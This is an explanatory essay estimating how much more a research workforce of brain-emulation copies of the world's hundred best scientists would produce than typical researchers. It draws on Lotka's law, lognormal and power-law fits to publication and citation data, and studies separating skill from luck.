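# Unequal research productivity and the payoff from copying only the best scientists

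## What would it mean to copy only the best scientists?

Scientists differ greatly in how much they produce, and in most fields a small minority writes a large share of the papers that others cite. Universities can train more scientists, but they have no reliable way of producing more like the very best. Brain emulation, which nobody has yet built, would get around that limit. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and work as that person would. Because it is software, anyone who has a copy can make more. A society with emulations could staff its research entirely with copies of, say, its hundred best scientists. The question is how much more that workforce would achieve than an equal number of typical researchers.

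Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, described how brain emulation would work in an interview for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?* A neuroscientist scans a brain in high spatial and chemical resolution. For every type of brain cell, researchers build a mathematical model of how it turns incoming signals into outgoing signals and internal changes. They then combine the scan and the cell models into a model of the whole brain and run it with artificial eyes, ears and hands attached. If the scan and the cell models are good enough, the emulation reacts to the world as the scanned person would. Making another copy requires only blank hardware. According to *The Age of Em* (Hanson 2016), the new copy starts with the same memories and mental habits as the old one, and the two diverge only through what happens to them afterwards.

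Mapping a human brain down to its synapses is still far from technically or economically feasible, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, from September 2026. Copying a chosen scientist would be even harder. Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, expects the first human emulations to be generic, pieced together from many people's data, and treats the transfer of one person's whole identity as more speculative. Running a human emulation would take about 20,000 graphics processors, even with the simplest possible model of each neuron. A single copy would therefore cost far more than a human scientist, so copying the best scientists would require much cheaper computing as well as much better neuroscience.

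### Where the idea comes from

Hanson's example in the io9 interview was a lawyer. If one emulation is trained to be a good lawyer, a billion copies of it can practise law. Since the whole profession can descend from a single brain, that brain might as well come from "the very best suited human", and the typical worker would then be as capable as the best people alive. Employers would have no financial reason to choose a less able worker, because a brilliant brain needs no larger computer than a mediocre one. Hanson expects competition to push wages down towards the cost of renting the computer, plus the cost of training divided by the number of trained copies, plus whatever it takes to keep two good candidates competing for the job. *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of his book, reports that he foresees an economy drawing on only a few hundred to a thousand originals.

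Holden Karnofsky's *The Duplicator* reaches the same idea through the theory of economic growth. The Duplicator is a machine from the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* that makes an identical copy of Calvin. In Karnofsky's version, it can make any number of copies of a person, each at a noticeable cost, and a copy can start from the person's present state of mind or an earlier one. He points out that much of the economy revolves around a few people who are hard to replace, and that many others work around their schedules. One example is Jennifer Doudna, the biologist who co-invented the gene-editing method CRISPR. Copies of Doudna could pursue every idea and experiment she has no time for. Other copies could retrain in physics, chemistry or computer science, and all of them could collaborate.

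Karnofsky also makes a second argument, which is easy to confuse with this one. People have ideas, ideas raise output, and output can support more people, who have more ideas. That loop stopped working when richer societies began to have fewer children, and a Duplicator would restart it. In his toy economy, 100 people make 100 units of goods a year, every ten units buy one more duplicate, and new ideas raise productivity by 5 per cent in the first year. Growth starts slowly and then becomes explosive. He thinks a real economy with a Duplicator could double in size every year or even every month, instead of every few decades as it does now.

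The toy economy would explode in the same way if the hundred people copied were picked at random, because the feedback loop depends on the number of people rather than their ability. Karnofsky's sequel, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, adds that digital people might run thousands or millions of times faster than humans. It also describes a kind of selection after copying, in which hundreds of copies try different approaches to a problem and the most successful one is copied to make the next batch. So only some of the reasons to expect a great deal from copied researchers depend on copying the best ones.

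The boldest version of the idea multiplies everything together. Hanson has quoted it in order to reject it. Its subject is research on artificial intelligence by conventional methods, without emulation, and it supposes that about a thousand researchers of average quality have worked on the problem at any one time. Replace them with a million emulations, each 100 times as good as the average researcher and each running at a million times human speed. The gain is then

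(1,000,000 ÷ 1,000) × 100 × 1,000,000 = 100,000,000,000.

Progress would be a hundred billion times faster, so three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second.

The arithmetic is correct, but it is doubtful that the factors are the right size or that they can simply be multiplied. A factor of 1,000 comes from headcount and a factor of a million from speed, and both cost money. Hanson notes that an emulation running a million times faster costs at least a million times as much. He also objects that the expected quality of researchers varies much less than their publication counts, and that extra research effort brings diminishing returns. Only the remaining factor of 100 depends on whose brains were scanned, and the calculation includes it just as an example, without evidence.

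### Two workforces

To isolate the effect of researcher quality, we can compare two workforces of a million emulations each, running at the same speed on the same hardware. One consists of 10,000 copies of each of the hundred best scientists, and the other consists of typical researchers. Because headcount, speed and hardware costs are equal, the ratio of the two workforces' output is the top-hundred multiple, which is the output per head of the best hundred researchers divided by that of the comparison group.

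This setup assumes that some person or market picks the right hundred people, that hardware is what limits the number of emulations, and that the 10,000 copies of each person diverge enough after copying to do different work.

It also leaves open whether "typical" means average or median, which matters a good deal. Suppose ten researchers publish 20, 6, 4, 2, 2, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 0 papers over some period, 40 in total. The mean, or average, is 4. The median, which is the midpoint between the fifth and sixth researchers in the ranking, is 2. The best researcher is therefore 10 times as productive as the median one but only 5 times as productive as the average, because the best researcher's own papers are half of the total and raise the average.

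Suppose for now that each copy publishes as much as its original. Ten copies of the best researcher would publish 200 papers, ten copies of a median researcher would publish 20, and the original ten researchers would publish 40. Copying the best researcher would therefore produce ten times as many papers as copying a median one, and five times as many as keeping the original ten.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. A random sample of a million researchers contains about 10,000 from the top 1 per cent, so the average already includes their discoveries. A workforce of copies of the median researcher contains no stars. The average is the right baseline for a society deciding whether to copy its hundred best scientists or a cross-section of its whole research community. The median is a legitimate baseline for comparing a star with an ordinary colleague, but it makes copying the best look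 better, and the difference tends to be larger in more unequal fields.

### How heavy is the tail?

Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when a small group at the top accounts for a large share of the total. Mathematicians usually reserve the term for how a distribution behaves at arbitrarily large values, which would rule out anything with an upper limit, such as the number of papers a person can write in a lifetime. In *How much does performance differ between people?*, an informal review of research, Daniel and Todd instead recommend treating it as a matter of degree, measured by the share that the top 1 per cent or 0.1 per cent holds within the range that occurs in practice. Across the fields where they found heavy tails, the share of the top 1 per cent ranged from 4 per cent to more than 80 per cent, so the label alone gives little idea of how unequal a field is.

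If a fraction *p* of researchers produces a share *S* of all output, their output per head is *S*/*p* times the average. In the ten-person example that is 0.5 ÷ 0.1, or 5. *How much do people differ in productivity?* (2021), Todd's summary of the same review for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the top 1 per cent of workers in many regular jobs produce 3 to 4 per cent of output, or 3 to 4 times the average. At the other extreme, about 1 per cent of the founders in a sample from the start-up investor Y Combinator held 80 per cent of the equity, or about 80 times the average.

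The formula also limits how far a group can exceed the average, because its share of output can't exceed the whole. In a field of 1,000 people, the best hundred can't be more than 10 times as productive as the average, even if the other 900 produce nothing. In a field of a million, the best hundred would be 100 times as productive as the average if they accounted for 1 per cent of the output. "A hundred times average" is therefore impossible for the best hundred in a small specialty but may be quite modest for the best hundred in the world. Daniel and Todd advise choosing the comparison population carefully for a related reason. Differences in wealth among billionaires are relevant to different questions than differences among all citizens.

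Two families of heavy-tailed distribution are common in research on scientific output. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of output follows a bell curve, whose standard deviation, σ, measures how unequal people are. The mean of a lognormal is e^(σ²/2) times its median, which is about 1.6 times for σ = 1, 3 times for σ = 1.5, and more than 7 times for σ = 2. In a very unequal field, the estimated gain from copying the best scientists can therefore change several-fold depending on whether they are compared with the mean or the median scientist. In a power law, the share of researchers above a given large output falls as a fixed power of that output. For example, researchers with at least ten times a given large output might always be a hundred times rarer than those with at least that output. Power-law tails eventually fall off more slowly than any lognormal tail, so the most extreme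 outputs are more likely under a power law.

### What a copy would inherit

All these figures describe a scientist's record, meaning what the person has already produced, including the effects of luck and circumstances. That work already exists, so a research workforce should be judged by expected productivity, which is what a scientist, or a fresh copy, can be expected to produce from now on. Daniel and Todd make the same distinction between "ex-post" performance, measured from finished work, and "ex-ante" performance, which has to be predicted.

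A person's past results can differ greatly from their expected results, as a lottery shows. Winnings are extremely heavy-tailed, yet as 80,000 Hours notes, every ticket had the same chance beforehand, so a million copies of last year's winner would be no better than anyone else at winning lotteries. If luck alone separated the ten researchers in the example, each would have an expected output of 4 papers, and ten copies of the star would publish about 40, the same as the original group. So would ten copies of the median researcher. If the difference came entirely from lasting personal traits, ten copies of the star would publish 200. Both cases fit the same publication record, so we can't tell from the record alone which is closer to the truth.

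Even if the best scientists have higher expected productivity, copying them may not speed up science in proportion. Suppose the best hundred have 100 times the average recorded output, but only 10 times the average after accounting for luck and circumstances. If doubling the rate of progress takes four times the research effort, a workforce of copies that are ten times as productive would make progress only about three times as fast. The benefit of copying the best therefore depends on how far ahead they are, how much of that lead a copy inherits, and how much the inherited lead speeds up progress.

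## How unequal is scientific output?

A century ago Alfred Lotka, a statistician at the Metropolitan Life Insurance Company, tried to measure "the part which men of different calibre contribute to the progress of science" by counting how often each scientist's name appeared in an index. Researchers have since repeated the exercise on millions of authors. They agree that a few people publish far more than the rest, but disagree about the shape of the distribution at its extreme top. The world's best hundred scientists are roughly one researcher in 100,000, and curves that look almost identical for ordinary researchers give very different estimates at that level.

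### Lotka's chemists and physicists

Lotka (1926), in *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, used two sources. One was the 1907–1916 name index of *Chemical Abstracts*, which listed practically all current work in chemistry. He counted the entries for each chemist whose surname began with A or B, leaving out companies and crediting joint papers to the senior author alone, which gave him 6,891 chemists. The other source was a short history of physics by Felix Auerbach, which ran up to 1900 and included only outstanding contributions. Its index gave him 1,325 physicists.

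In both cases the number of authors with *n* papers was close to C/*n*², where C is the share of authors with exactly one paper. The shares of all authors have to add up to 1, and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … is π²/6, so C must be 6/π², or about 0.61. About 61 per cent of authors should therefore have one paper, a quarter as many should have two, a ninth as many should have three, and so on. This is Lotka's law, and it fits his counts well:

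| Papers per author | Lotka's law | Chemists | Physicists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60.8% | 57.9% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 15.2% | 15.4% | 15.4% |
| 3 | 6.8% | 7.2% | 9.6% |
| 4 | 3.8% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 2.4% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.5% |

Lotka thought it remarkable that a list of nearly everything and a list of only the best work gave such similar results. But the physics list leaves out every physicist who never made an outstanding contribution, so inequality among all physicists must have been greater than in his figures.

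His table also lets us calculate the top-hundred multiple directly for chemists. The hundred most prolific had about 46 papers each, which is 14 times the average of 3.3 and 46 times the median of 1. But they were the top hundred of only 6,891 chemists, a far less exclusive group than the top hundred of all the world's scientists.

### Why the law fails at the top

Lotka fitted his law, the best-known law of scientific productivity, without the authors who had the most papers, because there were too few of them to give steady numbers. He excluded chemists with more than 30 papers and physicists with more than 17. Bensman and Smolinsky (2016), in *Lotka's Inverse Square Law of Scientific Productivity*, calculated that this removed 17 per cent of the chemists' papers and 13 per cent of the physicists'. Only 71 chemists were excluded, about 1 per cent of the total. Lotka then plotted the remaining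 counts on logarithmic scales and drew a straight line through them, which statisticians now consider an unreliable way to identify a power law.

Lotka's law predicts about 83 chemists with more than 50 papers, but Lotka found only 26. He nevertheless believed that there were slightly more extremely prolific authors than his law implied. Smolinsky (2015), in *Discrete power law with exponential cutoff and Lotka's Law*, fitted the full data with a power law multiplied by an exponential cutoff, which makes very large totals rarer. In the fitted curve, the cutoff divides the number of authors by 2.7 for every additional 58 papers, on top of the decline from the power law. The new curve fitted much better, although Smolinsky warns that with nearly 7,000 authors even a small difference between curves can look statistically decisive.

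The two curves give very different results when extended to 10 million researchers. Under Lotka's law, the hundredth most prolific researcher would have written about 60,000 papers in the decade, or nearly 17 a day. Under Smolinsky's curve, the top hundred would have written about 310 papers each, a little over 90 times the average. The second result is at least physically possible, but Smolinsky's curve implies only about a 1 per cent chance that a sample of 6,891 chemists would include anyone with 346 papers, and the sample did include one, the Swiss biochemist Emil Abderhalden. Lotka suggested treating such totals separately because Abderhalden had help producing them.

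Output in Lotka's data is less concentrated than a related rule predicts. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, proposed in *Little Science, Big Science* (1963) that half of all papers come from the square root of the number of authors. In a field of 10,000 people, 100 would write half of the papers. Lotka counted 6,891 chemists, so the rule predicts that the top 83 wrote half of the papers. They wrote 18 per cent, and it took about 600 chemists to account for half. Among the physicists, the rule predicts that the top 36 made half of the contributions, but they made 22 per cent.

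Price's law can't be true in general, because it contradicts itself when fields are combined. Suppose ten similar fields each have 10,000 authors, and in each field 100 authors write half of the papers, as the law requires. Together the fields have 100,000 authors, of whom 1,000 write half of the papers. But under the law that number should be 316, the square root of 100,000. Applied to 10 million researchers, the law would mean that about 3,200 people write half of the world's papers, at about 1,600 times the average rate.

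### Lognormal or power law?

The main alternative to a power law is the lognormal distribution. In 1957, the physicist William Shockley found that it described the publication counts of 88 research staff at Brookhaven National Laboratory. He proposed that writing a paper requires several separate abilities whose effects multiply. A sample of 88 is enough to show that output is skewed, but it contains almost no information about the most productive one in a thousand researchers, let alone one in 100,000.

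Fronczak, Fronczak and Hołyst later studied a much larger sample in *Publish or perish*. They counted the papers of more than 3 million authors in INSPEC, a database covering physics, electrical engineering and computing, from 1969 to 2004. A lognormal with σ = 1.69 fitted the counts well. So did two power laws joined together, in which the number of authors with *n* papers fell as 1/*n*^1.67 for small and medium *n* and as 1/*n*^2.87 for the largest. Neither fit matched Lotka's exponent of 2. A lognormal with a large σ can easily look like a power law over the range of the data, so even a sample of 3 million authors was not enough to tell which family was right.

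A σ of 1.69 is very large, and it probably overstates how much working researchers differ. INSPEC includes everyone who ever published a paper in these fields, including students who wrote one and left. The heavy tail came from authors whose papers spanned at least 18 years. Among people who started in the same year, the distribution was nearly exponential after six years and became heavy-tailed only as the group aged, so some of the spread reflects differences in career length. The database also identified people by surname and initials, so two authors with the same name would have counted as one more prolific author. The fitted lognormal implies that the top hundred authors each wrote about 2,000 papers over 36 years, or more than one a week.

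Studies of established scientists find much less inequality. Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues (2026), in *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration*, counted the publications of 26,876 holders of a competitive Brazilian research fellowship, all with at least ten articles and a career of ten years or more. The counts closely followed a lognormal distribution with σ = 0.75, which fitted better than power laws did. When samples were simulated from this distribution, 46 per cent of them fitted it worse than the real data did. The median researcher had about 68 papers and the average was about 90. Under this distribution, the top hundred would have about 650 papers each, only seven times the average.

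Grants show a similar pattern. Zhukov, Tsiamyrtzis and Pavlidis (2026), in *On the nature of human performance in competitive endeavors*, studied 524 biologists with grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1,323 computer scientists with grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF). All were American academics who won at least two awards between 1996 and 2016. The biologists had a median of 16 awards, a mean of 25 and a maximum of 213. The computer scientists had a median of 8, a mean of 10 and a maximum of 79. In both groups, the most successful person had about eight times the mean number of awards.

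Zhukov and colleagues compared how well a lognormal, a power law and a thin-tailed geometric curve fitted roughly the top 80 per cent of each group. A geometric curve results if the chance of another award doesn't depend on how many a person already has. The lognormal fitted best in both groups, and the power law failed in both. The geometric curve failed for the biologists and only just passed for the computer scientists. The one exception among the grant cohorts was biologists who won their first award between 1996 and 2000, around the time that the NIH budget doubled. For them, the geometric curve fitted slightly better than the lognormal, which suggests that even the shape of the distribution can depend on how much money is available.

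If the grant totals were exactly lognormal, the ratio of mean to median would imply a σ of about 0.95 for the biologists and 0.63 for the computer scientists. Both values, like the Brazilian one, describe people who had already succeeded. Including researchers with one grant or none would raise both values. Grants are also an input to research, so the number of awards measures fundraising success more directly than it measures discoveries.

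The lognormal doesn't always fit well. Delabays and Tyloo (2022), in *Heavy-Tailed Distribution of the Number of Papers within Scientific Journals*, counted how many papers each author had published in each of 14 journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*. A power law fitted none of the journals, and in most the tail was lighter than a power law's, which they attribute partly to careers ending. They also rejected the lognormal because it was far from the data. Cortés, Mora-Valencia and Perote (2016) found that lognormal curves tended to underestimate the most productive researchers.

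Of the candidate distributions, only a power law with Lotka's exponent and no upper limit can safely be ruled out. The lognormal is the best simple description of most of these samples, but none of them tests whether it holds for the top one in 100,000 scientists. The evidence is mixed on whether it overestimates or underestimates the output of the most productive scientists.

### Citations are more concentrated than papers

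Citations are a rough measure of how much other scientists use a piece of work. Nielsen and Andersen (2021), whose results appear in *Young Male and Female Scientists* (2023), studied 4 million authors and 26 million papers. The most cited 1 per cent of authors received 14 per cent of all citations in 2000 and 21 per cent in 2015.

That increase shows how citations can mislead as a measure of productivity. Over the same period, the top 1 per cent did not write more papers when credit for joint work was divided among the authors, and their impact per paper did not rise. An analyst relying on citation shares alone would conclude that elite scientists had become 50 per cent more productive relative to everyone else.

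More recent figures for individual universities fall in the same range. Frahm and Shepelyansky (2026), in *Gini coefficient of scientists and universities*, collected Google Scholar data in September 2026 for eight institutions, including Princeton, Cambridge and ETH Zurich. The share of citations held by the top 1 per cent of scientists ranged from 14 per cent at the École normale supérieure in Paris to 30 per cent at Sapienza University in Rome. At Princeton, about 25 people held 21 per cent. These percentages come from an unusual calculation that excluded everyone with fewer than 500 citations and subtracted 500 from everyone else's total. For Princeton, this gave a more equal distribution than including everyone with at least one citation.

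Very highly cited papers are even more concentrated. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014) found that fewer than 1 per cent of scientists, about 150,000 people, published every year for 16 years. This group accounted for 87 per cent of the papers with more than 1,000 citations. But a paper counts towards the 87 per cent if even one of its authors is in the group, so the figure exaggerates how much of the work the group did.

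### What a paper count leaves out

A paper count gives a minor note and a major discovery the same weight. Even a single outstanding scientist's papers vary widely in how often they are cited. Frahm and Shepelyansky found that for 15 Nobel laureates, the most cited 1 per cent of their articles received 30 per cent of their citations on average, and the less cited half received under 3 per cent. For Jennifer Doudna, the CRISPR biologist in Karnofsky's example, about seven of her 695 articles account for 35 per cent of her citations. Copying the scientists with the most papers would therefore not be the same as copying those who made major discoveries, though the two groups surely overlap.

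Shared authorship causes a different problem. Lotka gave all the credit to the senior author, while most modern studies give every author full credit. *The Skewness of Scientific Productivity* (Ruiz-Castillo and Costas, 2014), for example, counted an article once for each of its authors, which gave 17.2 million authors a combined total of 48.2 million articles between 2003 and 2011. As research teams grow, full credit makes scientists look more productive. According to *Productivity of a Scientist*, a textbook chapter from Cambridge University Press, physicists' paper counts have risen sharply in recent decades because they co-author many more papers.

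Particle physics is the extreme case. In two physics journals, Delabays and Tyloo found that unusually many authors had the same high paper count, and traced this to ATLAS and CMS, two very large experiments at CERN, near Geneva. Members of such a collaboration can all have hundreds of papers without being individually exceptional.

Crediting every author with the whole paper is especially misleading for a workforce of copies. Suppose a professor signs 40 papers a year, each with nine co-authors, and all ten authors do equal shares of the work. Full counting gives the professor 40 papers and fractional counting gives 4. If copies of the professor replaced everybody, they would still have to do the co-authors' share, so ten copies would together produce 40 papers a year rather than the 400 that full counting implies.

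Output also differs by field. In the Brazilian sample, the median researcher had 126 papers in the health sciences, 60 in the exact and earth sciences, and 36 in linguistics, literature and the arts. The top of a worldwide ranking by raw paper count would therefore include many medical researchers and hardly any linguists, for reasons that have little to do with ability. Pooling fields also inflates σ, since the differences between fields add to the differences between people. Comparing scientists with others in their own field at the same career stage would be better, but each group would be smaller, so its top hundred would be less exceptional.

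### The top-hundred multiple at face value

Suppose that the world has 10 million researchers, which is a round assumption, and that their output is lognormal. Four quantities give the top-hundred multiple:

- *p* is the fraction of researchers in the top group, here 100 ÷ 10,000,000 = 0.00001.
- *z* is the number of standard deviations above the middle of a bell curve that leaves only the fraction *p* above it, here 4.265.
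- σ is the standard deviation of the logarithm of output.
- Φ(*x*) is the fraction of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*.

The top group's share of all output is Φ(σ − *z*). If we pick a random paper instead of a random researcher, prolific people are more likely to be chosen. For a lognormal, this shifts the bell curve of log output up by σ standard deviations. The cutoff for the top hundred was *z* standard deviations above the middle of the old curve, so it is only *z* − σ above the middle of the new one, and the fraction of papers beyond it is Φ(σ − *z*). Dividing that share by *p* gives the group's productivity as a multiple of the average. With σ = 1, the top hundred make up 0.001 per cent of researchers but produce 0.055 per cent of all papers, so they are 55 times as productive as the average.

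Under a power law, inequality depends on the tail exponent α, the fixed power with which the fraction of researchers above a given output falls. If the power law holds for all researchers, including the least productive, the top fraction *p* produces a share *p*^(1 − 1/α) of all output, or *p*^(−1/α) times the average per person. Studies like Lotka's usually report how the number of authors with exactly *n* papers declines, and that exponent is α + 1. It is 2 in Lotka's law, so α = 1, for which the formula gives a multiple of 100,000 and assigns all scientific output to the top hundred researchers.

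| Distribution of output | Nearest measurement | Top hundred ÷ average | Top hundred ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, σ = 0.5 | Below all the samples | 8 | 9 |
| Lognormal, σ = 0.75 | Papers of Brazilian fellows | 22 | 29 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1 | NIH awards to biologists | 55 | 90 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.5 | Worldwide citations in 2015 | 285 | 880 |
| Lognormal, σ = 1.69 | Papers of all INSPEC authors | 500 | 2,100 |
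| Power law, α = 3 | Steeper than the INSPEC tail | 46 | 55 |
| Power law, α = 2 | Close to the INSPEC tail (1.87) | 316 | 450 |

The result depends much more on σ than on the number of researchers. With σ = 1, increasing the number of researchers from 5 million to 20 million raises the multiple over the average from 47 to 63. Raising σ from 1 to 1.5 multiplies the result by five.

The choice of curve can matter even more than σ. In 2015, the top 1 per cent of authors received 21 per cent of citations. A lognormal fitted to that share has σ = 1.52 and implies that the top hundred authors are cited about 300 times as much as the average author. A power law fitted to the same share has α = 1.51 and implies a ratio of about 2,000. Neither curve was fitted to data on the top hundred, and their estimates for that group differ almost sevenfold.

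The samples of established researchers, with σ between about 0.6 and 1, imply a multiple of roughly 15 to 55 over the average. That is probably too low for the whole research workforce, because the samples left out the least productive people. The INSPEC figure of 500 is probably too high, because it includes people who barely had a research career and gives each coauthor full credit for joint papers. The hundredfold lead in the calculation that Hanson rejected requires a σ of about 1.2, which is plausible for working researchers, although none of these studies measured it directly.

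## How much of a star's record is skill rather than luck?

The multiples calculated so far, such as 55 for σ = 1, are based on the assumption that a copy would repeat a star's whole record, including the part due to luck. Correcting them requires estimating how much of the difference between scientists comes from lasting personal traits.

### Eight abilities that multiply

Shockley explained the lognormal curve he found at Brookhaven by several abilities that multiply. As an ecologist's essay, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, recounts, he listed eight things a scientist has to do to publish a paper:

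1. think of a good problem
2. be able to work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write up
5. write adequately
6. profit from criticism
7. find the determination to submit the paper
8. persist with the changes that the journal wants

In this model, a scientist's publication rate is proportional to the product of the probabilities of clearing each of the eight hurdles. Someone who is 50 per cent better than average at every hurdle therefore publishes about 26 times as much as the average scientist (1.5⁸). The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and sums of many independent quantities tend towards a bell curve, so the model produces a roughly lognormal distribution of publication rates.

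In this model, a researcher can be highly productive without being a genius at any one thing. If σ = 1 and the eight abilities vary equally and independently, the hundredth most productive of 10 million researchers would be only about 1.7 times as good as the median researcher at each ability. Shockley, who managed researchers, concluded that a laboratory should pay whatever it takes to get such people, since the best might cost 50 to 100 per cent more than an average researcher and produce ten times as much.

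Each of the eight factors is the probability of clearing a hurdle, though, so none can exceed 1. A scientist can be 50 per cent better than average at every hurdle only if the average scientist clears each one at most two-thirds of the time, and so completes no more than 4 per cent of attempted papers. If the average scientist cleared each hurdle 90 per cent of the time, even a perfect scientist would publish only 2.3 times as much.

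Readers of the essay raised two further objections. Collaborators can clear a hurdle for someone who is bad at it, so a star's record may reflect skills the star lacks. The ability to work on a problem also depends partly on getting money and equipment, which a brain scan would not show.

A more basic difficulty is that luck can multiply too. To publish a finding, a scientist needs the experiment to work, no rival to publish first, and the referees to like the result. Joo, Aguinis and Bradley argue in *Not All Nonnormal Distributions Are Created Equal* that each shape of output distribution points to its own generating process. But even if a lognormal curve shows that advantages multiply, it can't show whether they come from ability or luck.

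### The best paper comes at random

In *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, Sinatra, Wang and colleagues (2016) separated skill from luck by looking at how impact varies within a career. They reconstructed the careers of 2,887 physicists who had published in the *Physical Review* journals for at least 20 years, and measured each paper's impact by its citations after ten years. Physicists' most cited papers were equally likely to be anywhere in their sequence of papers. Frank Wilczek won a Nobel Prize for his first paper, and John Fenn won his for work he published after Yale had forced him to retire. Physicists tend to publish their best work in the first 20 years of their careers, but only because of how many papers they write in those years.

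One might conclude that impact is a lottery and that prolific scientists simply hold more tickets. Sinatra and colleagues tested this with a model in which every paper by every physicist draws its impact from the same pool. It failed, because it could not explain why the physicists with the biggest hits also had consistently well-cited papers apart from those hits. So they gave each physicist a fixed personal factor, Q:

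citations of a paper = Q × p

Here *p* is the luck of the project, drawn separately for each paper from the same distribution for everybody. Three physicists in the data had each written about 100 papers, but their Q values were 9.99, 3.31 and 1.49. One lucky hit hardly affects Q, because Q depends on the average logarithm of a person's citations.

Q was also stable. Among 823 physicists with at least 50 papers, 95 per cent showed no more difference in Q between the first and second halves of their careers than chance would produce. Ranking physicists by Q identified Nobel laureates better than ranking them by total citations, and ranking them by number of papers did worst. The model's forecasts of individual careers were less impressive. It used a physicist's first 20 papers to predict their h-index (the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations) after 40 papers.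 The true value fell within two standard deviations of the prediction for 71 per cent of physicists, compared with the roughly 95 per cent expected if the model's uncertainty estimates were correct.

In logarithms, the variance of *p* was 0.93 and that of Q was 0.21, so differences between scientists accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation between individual papers. *Success and luck in creative careers* (Janosov, Battiston and Sinatra, 2019) applied the same method to 1.2 million scientists in 14 fields, along with film-makers, musicians and authors. Luck's share in science ranged from 52 per cent in theoretical computer science to 56 per cent in space science and astronomy, which leaves 44 to 48 per cent for differences between scientists. The 18 per cent figure may be lower because the physicists, who all published in one family of journals and had already spent 20 years in the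 profession, differed less from one another.

These percentages describe single papers, so none of them should be used as the inherited share *s*. Over a career, the luck largely averages out. In the 2016 model, a physicist with 30 papers gets 30 independent draws of *p*. With the model's estimates for Q and for the number of papers, chance in individual papers accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variance in the logarithm of total citations. The figure is about 40 per cent for citations to the most cited paper alone, because one very good draw is enough to produce a high count. Choosing the hundred originals by their greatest discovery would therefore select for luck much more than choosing them by their whole body of work.

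### Is Q an ability?

Sinatra and colleagues describe Q as a scientist's ability to make the most of a project, but say they don't know how far it depends on education, institution, gender or subfield. The mathematics would be the same if Q reflected any of these. *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (2026) cites that uncertainty as one of three reasons not to read Q as a person's ability or quality. For example, a physicist who spends 30 years in an excellent department may have a high and very stable Q because of the department.

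Simkin (2020), in *Success in creative careers depends little on product quality*, goes further and disputes that the model has separated talent from luck at all. According to *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021), a modified version of an older model can also explain the pattern. In the older model, scientists cite a few papers at random and copy some of those papers' references, so papers that already have many citations collect more. The original version could not reproduce the consistency of the best-cited physicists, but the modified one can, so Q's good fit to the data does not establish what Q is.

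Liu and colleagues later found that a scientist's best works tend to come back to back, in hot streaks, rather than being scattered at random across a career. The streaks begin at random points, usually after a period of exploration. If part of a star's record comes from a temporary state, such as having just found a rich topic, a copy scanned at the start of a streak might be far more productive than one scanned ten years later.

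### Can anyone spot a star in advance?

The best evidence that some of the difference between scientists is personal comes from tests they took before they had a research record. In *Invisible Geniuses*, Agarwal and Gaule (2020) followed contestants in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school pupils, into their adult careers. Those who excelled as teenagers were especially capable of advancing mathematics later, and *Talent matters* (Agarwal and Gaulé 2018), an earlier draft, calls the correlation strong. Daniel and Todd point out that it holds even among people who competed in the same year and took their doctorates in the same department, so the quality of the department is unlikely to explain it.

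Agarwal and Gaule also found that contestants from low-income countries went on to publish 34 per cent fewer papers and receive 56 per cent fewer citations than equally talented contestants from rich countries. A committee that used citations to choose whom to copy would overlook many of the contestants from low-income countries, even though their copies might do as well as anyone in a good laboratory.

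Mathematics may be an unusually favourable case. Hanson thinks that people often differ more in their ability at pure mathematics than in other abilities, and that pure mathematics contributes only a little to innovation. Some mathematicians doubt that contests measure even mathematical ability. *Great Mathematicians on Math Competitions and “Genius”* quotes Goro Shimura, who thought young people serious about mathematics would lose nothing by ignoring the Olympiad. It also reports a lecture in which Andrew Wiles, who proved Fermat's Last Theorem, described how contests differ from research. Their point is compatible with the correlation, since a contest can be a poor imitation of research and still help predict who will be good at it.

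In a study published in *Science* in December 2025, Arne Güllich and colleagues looked at more than 34,000 top performers, including Nobel laureates, chess players, composers and Olympic champions. According to the newsletter *Why early prodigies rarely become world class adults*, they found that exceptional children and exceptional adults are mostly different people. This finding and the Olympiad evidence can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose one child in 1,000 is a prodigy, and prodigies are 50 times as likely as other children to become world-class. Only about 5 per cent of world-class adults will then have been prodigies. Early tests would help to find good originals, but relying on them alone would miss most of the best.

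### Do top producers stay on top?

The most productive scientists often stay that way, which would be unlikely if their records were mostly luck. Kwiek and Szymula (2025), in *Quantifying lifetime productivity changes*, studied 320,564 scientists in 38 countries who had been publishing for at least 25 years, and ranked each against others in the same discipline at the same career stage. About half of those in the top tenth at one stage were still there at the next, compared with the 10 per cent expected by chance. No more than about 1 per cent moved between the bottom tenth and the top tenth.

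Smaller studies have also found that high productivity often persists. Turner and Mairesse studied 497 French physicists and found that 66 per cent of the most productive quarter stayed in that quarter between 1986 and 1997. Abramo and colleagues followed 2,883 top performers in Italy through three four-year periods, and 35 per cent remained top performers throughout. *Study on persistence in research productivity produces implications for hiring policies* (2023) found that Polish full professors who had been highly productive as associate professors had 4.6 times the odds of being in the top class. High productivity a stage earlier, as an assistant professor, multiplied the odds by 2.8.

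The figure of one half allows a rough estimate of how much lasting differences and luck each contribute. If the logarithms of output at two career stages follow bell curves, half of the top tenth at one stage will still be in the top tenth at the next when the correlation between the stages is about 0.73. Lasting differences would then explain about 73 per cent of the variance at any one stage, and short-term luck would explain the rest. A record covering three stages averages out some of that luck, so lasting differences would explain about 89 per cent of its variance.

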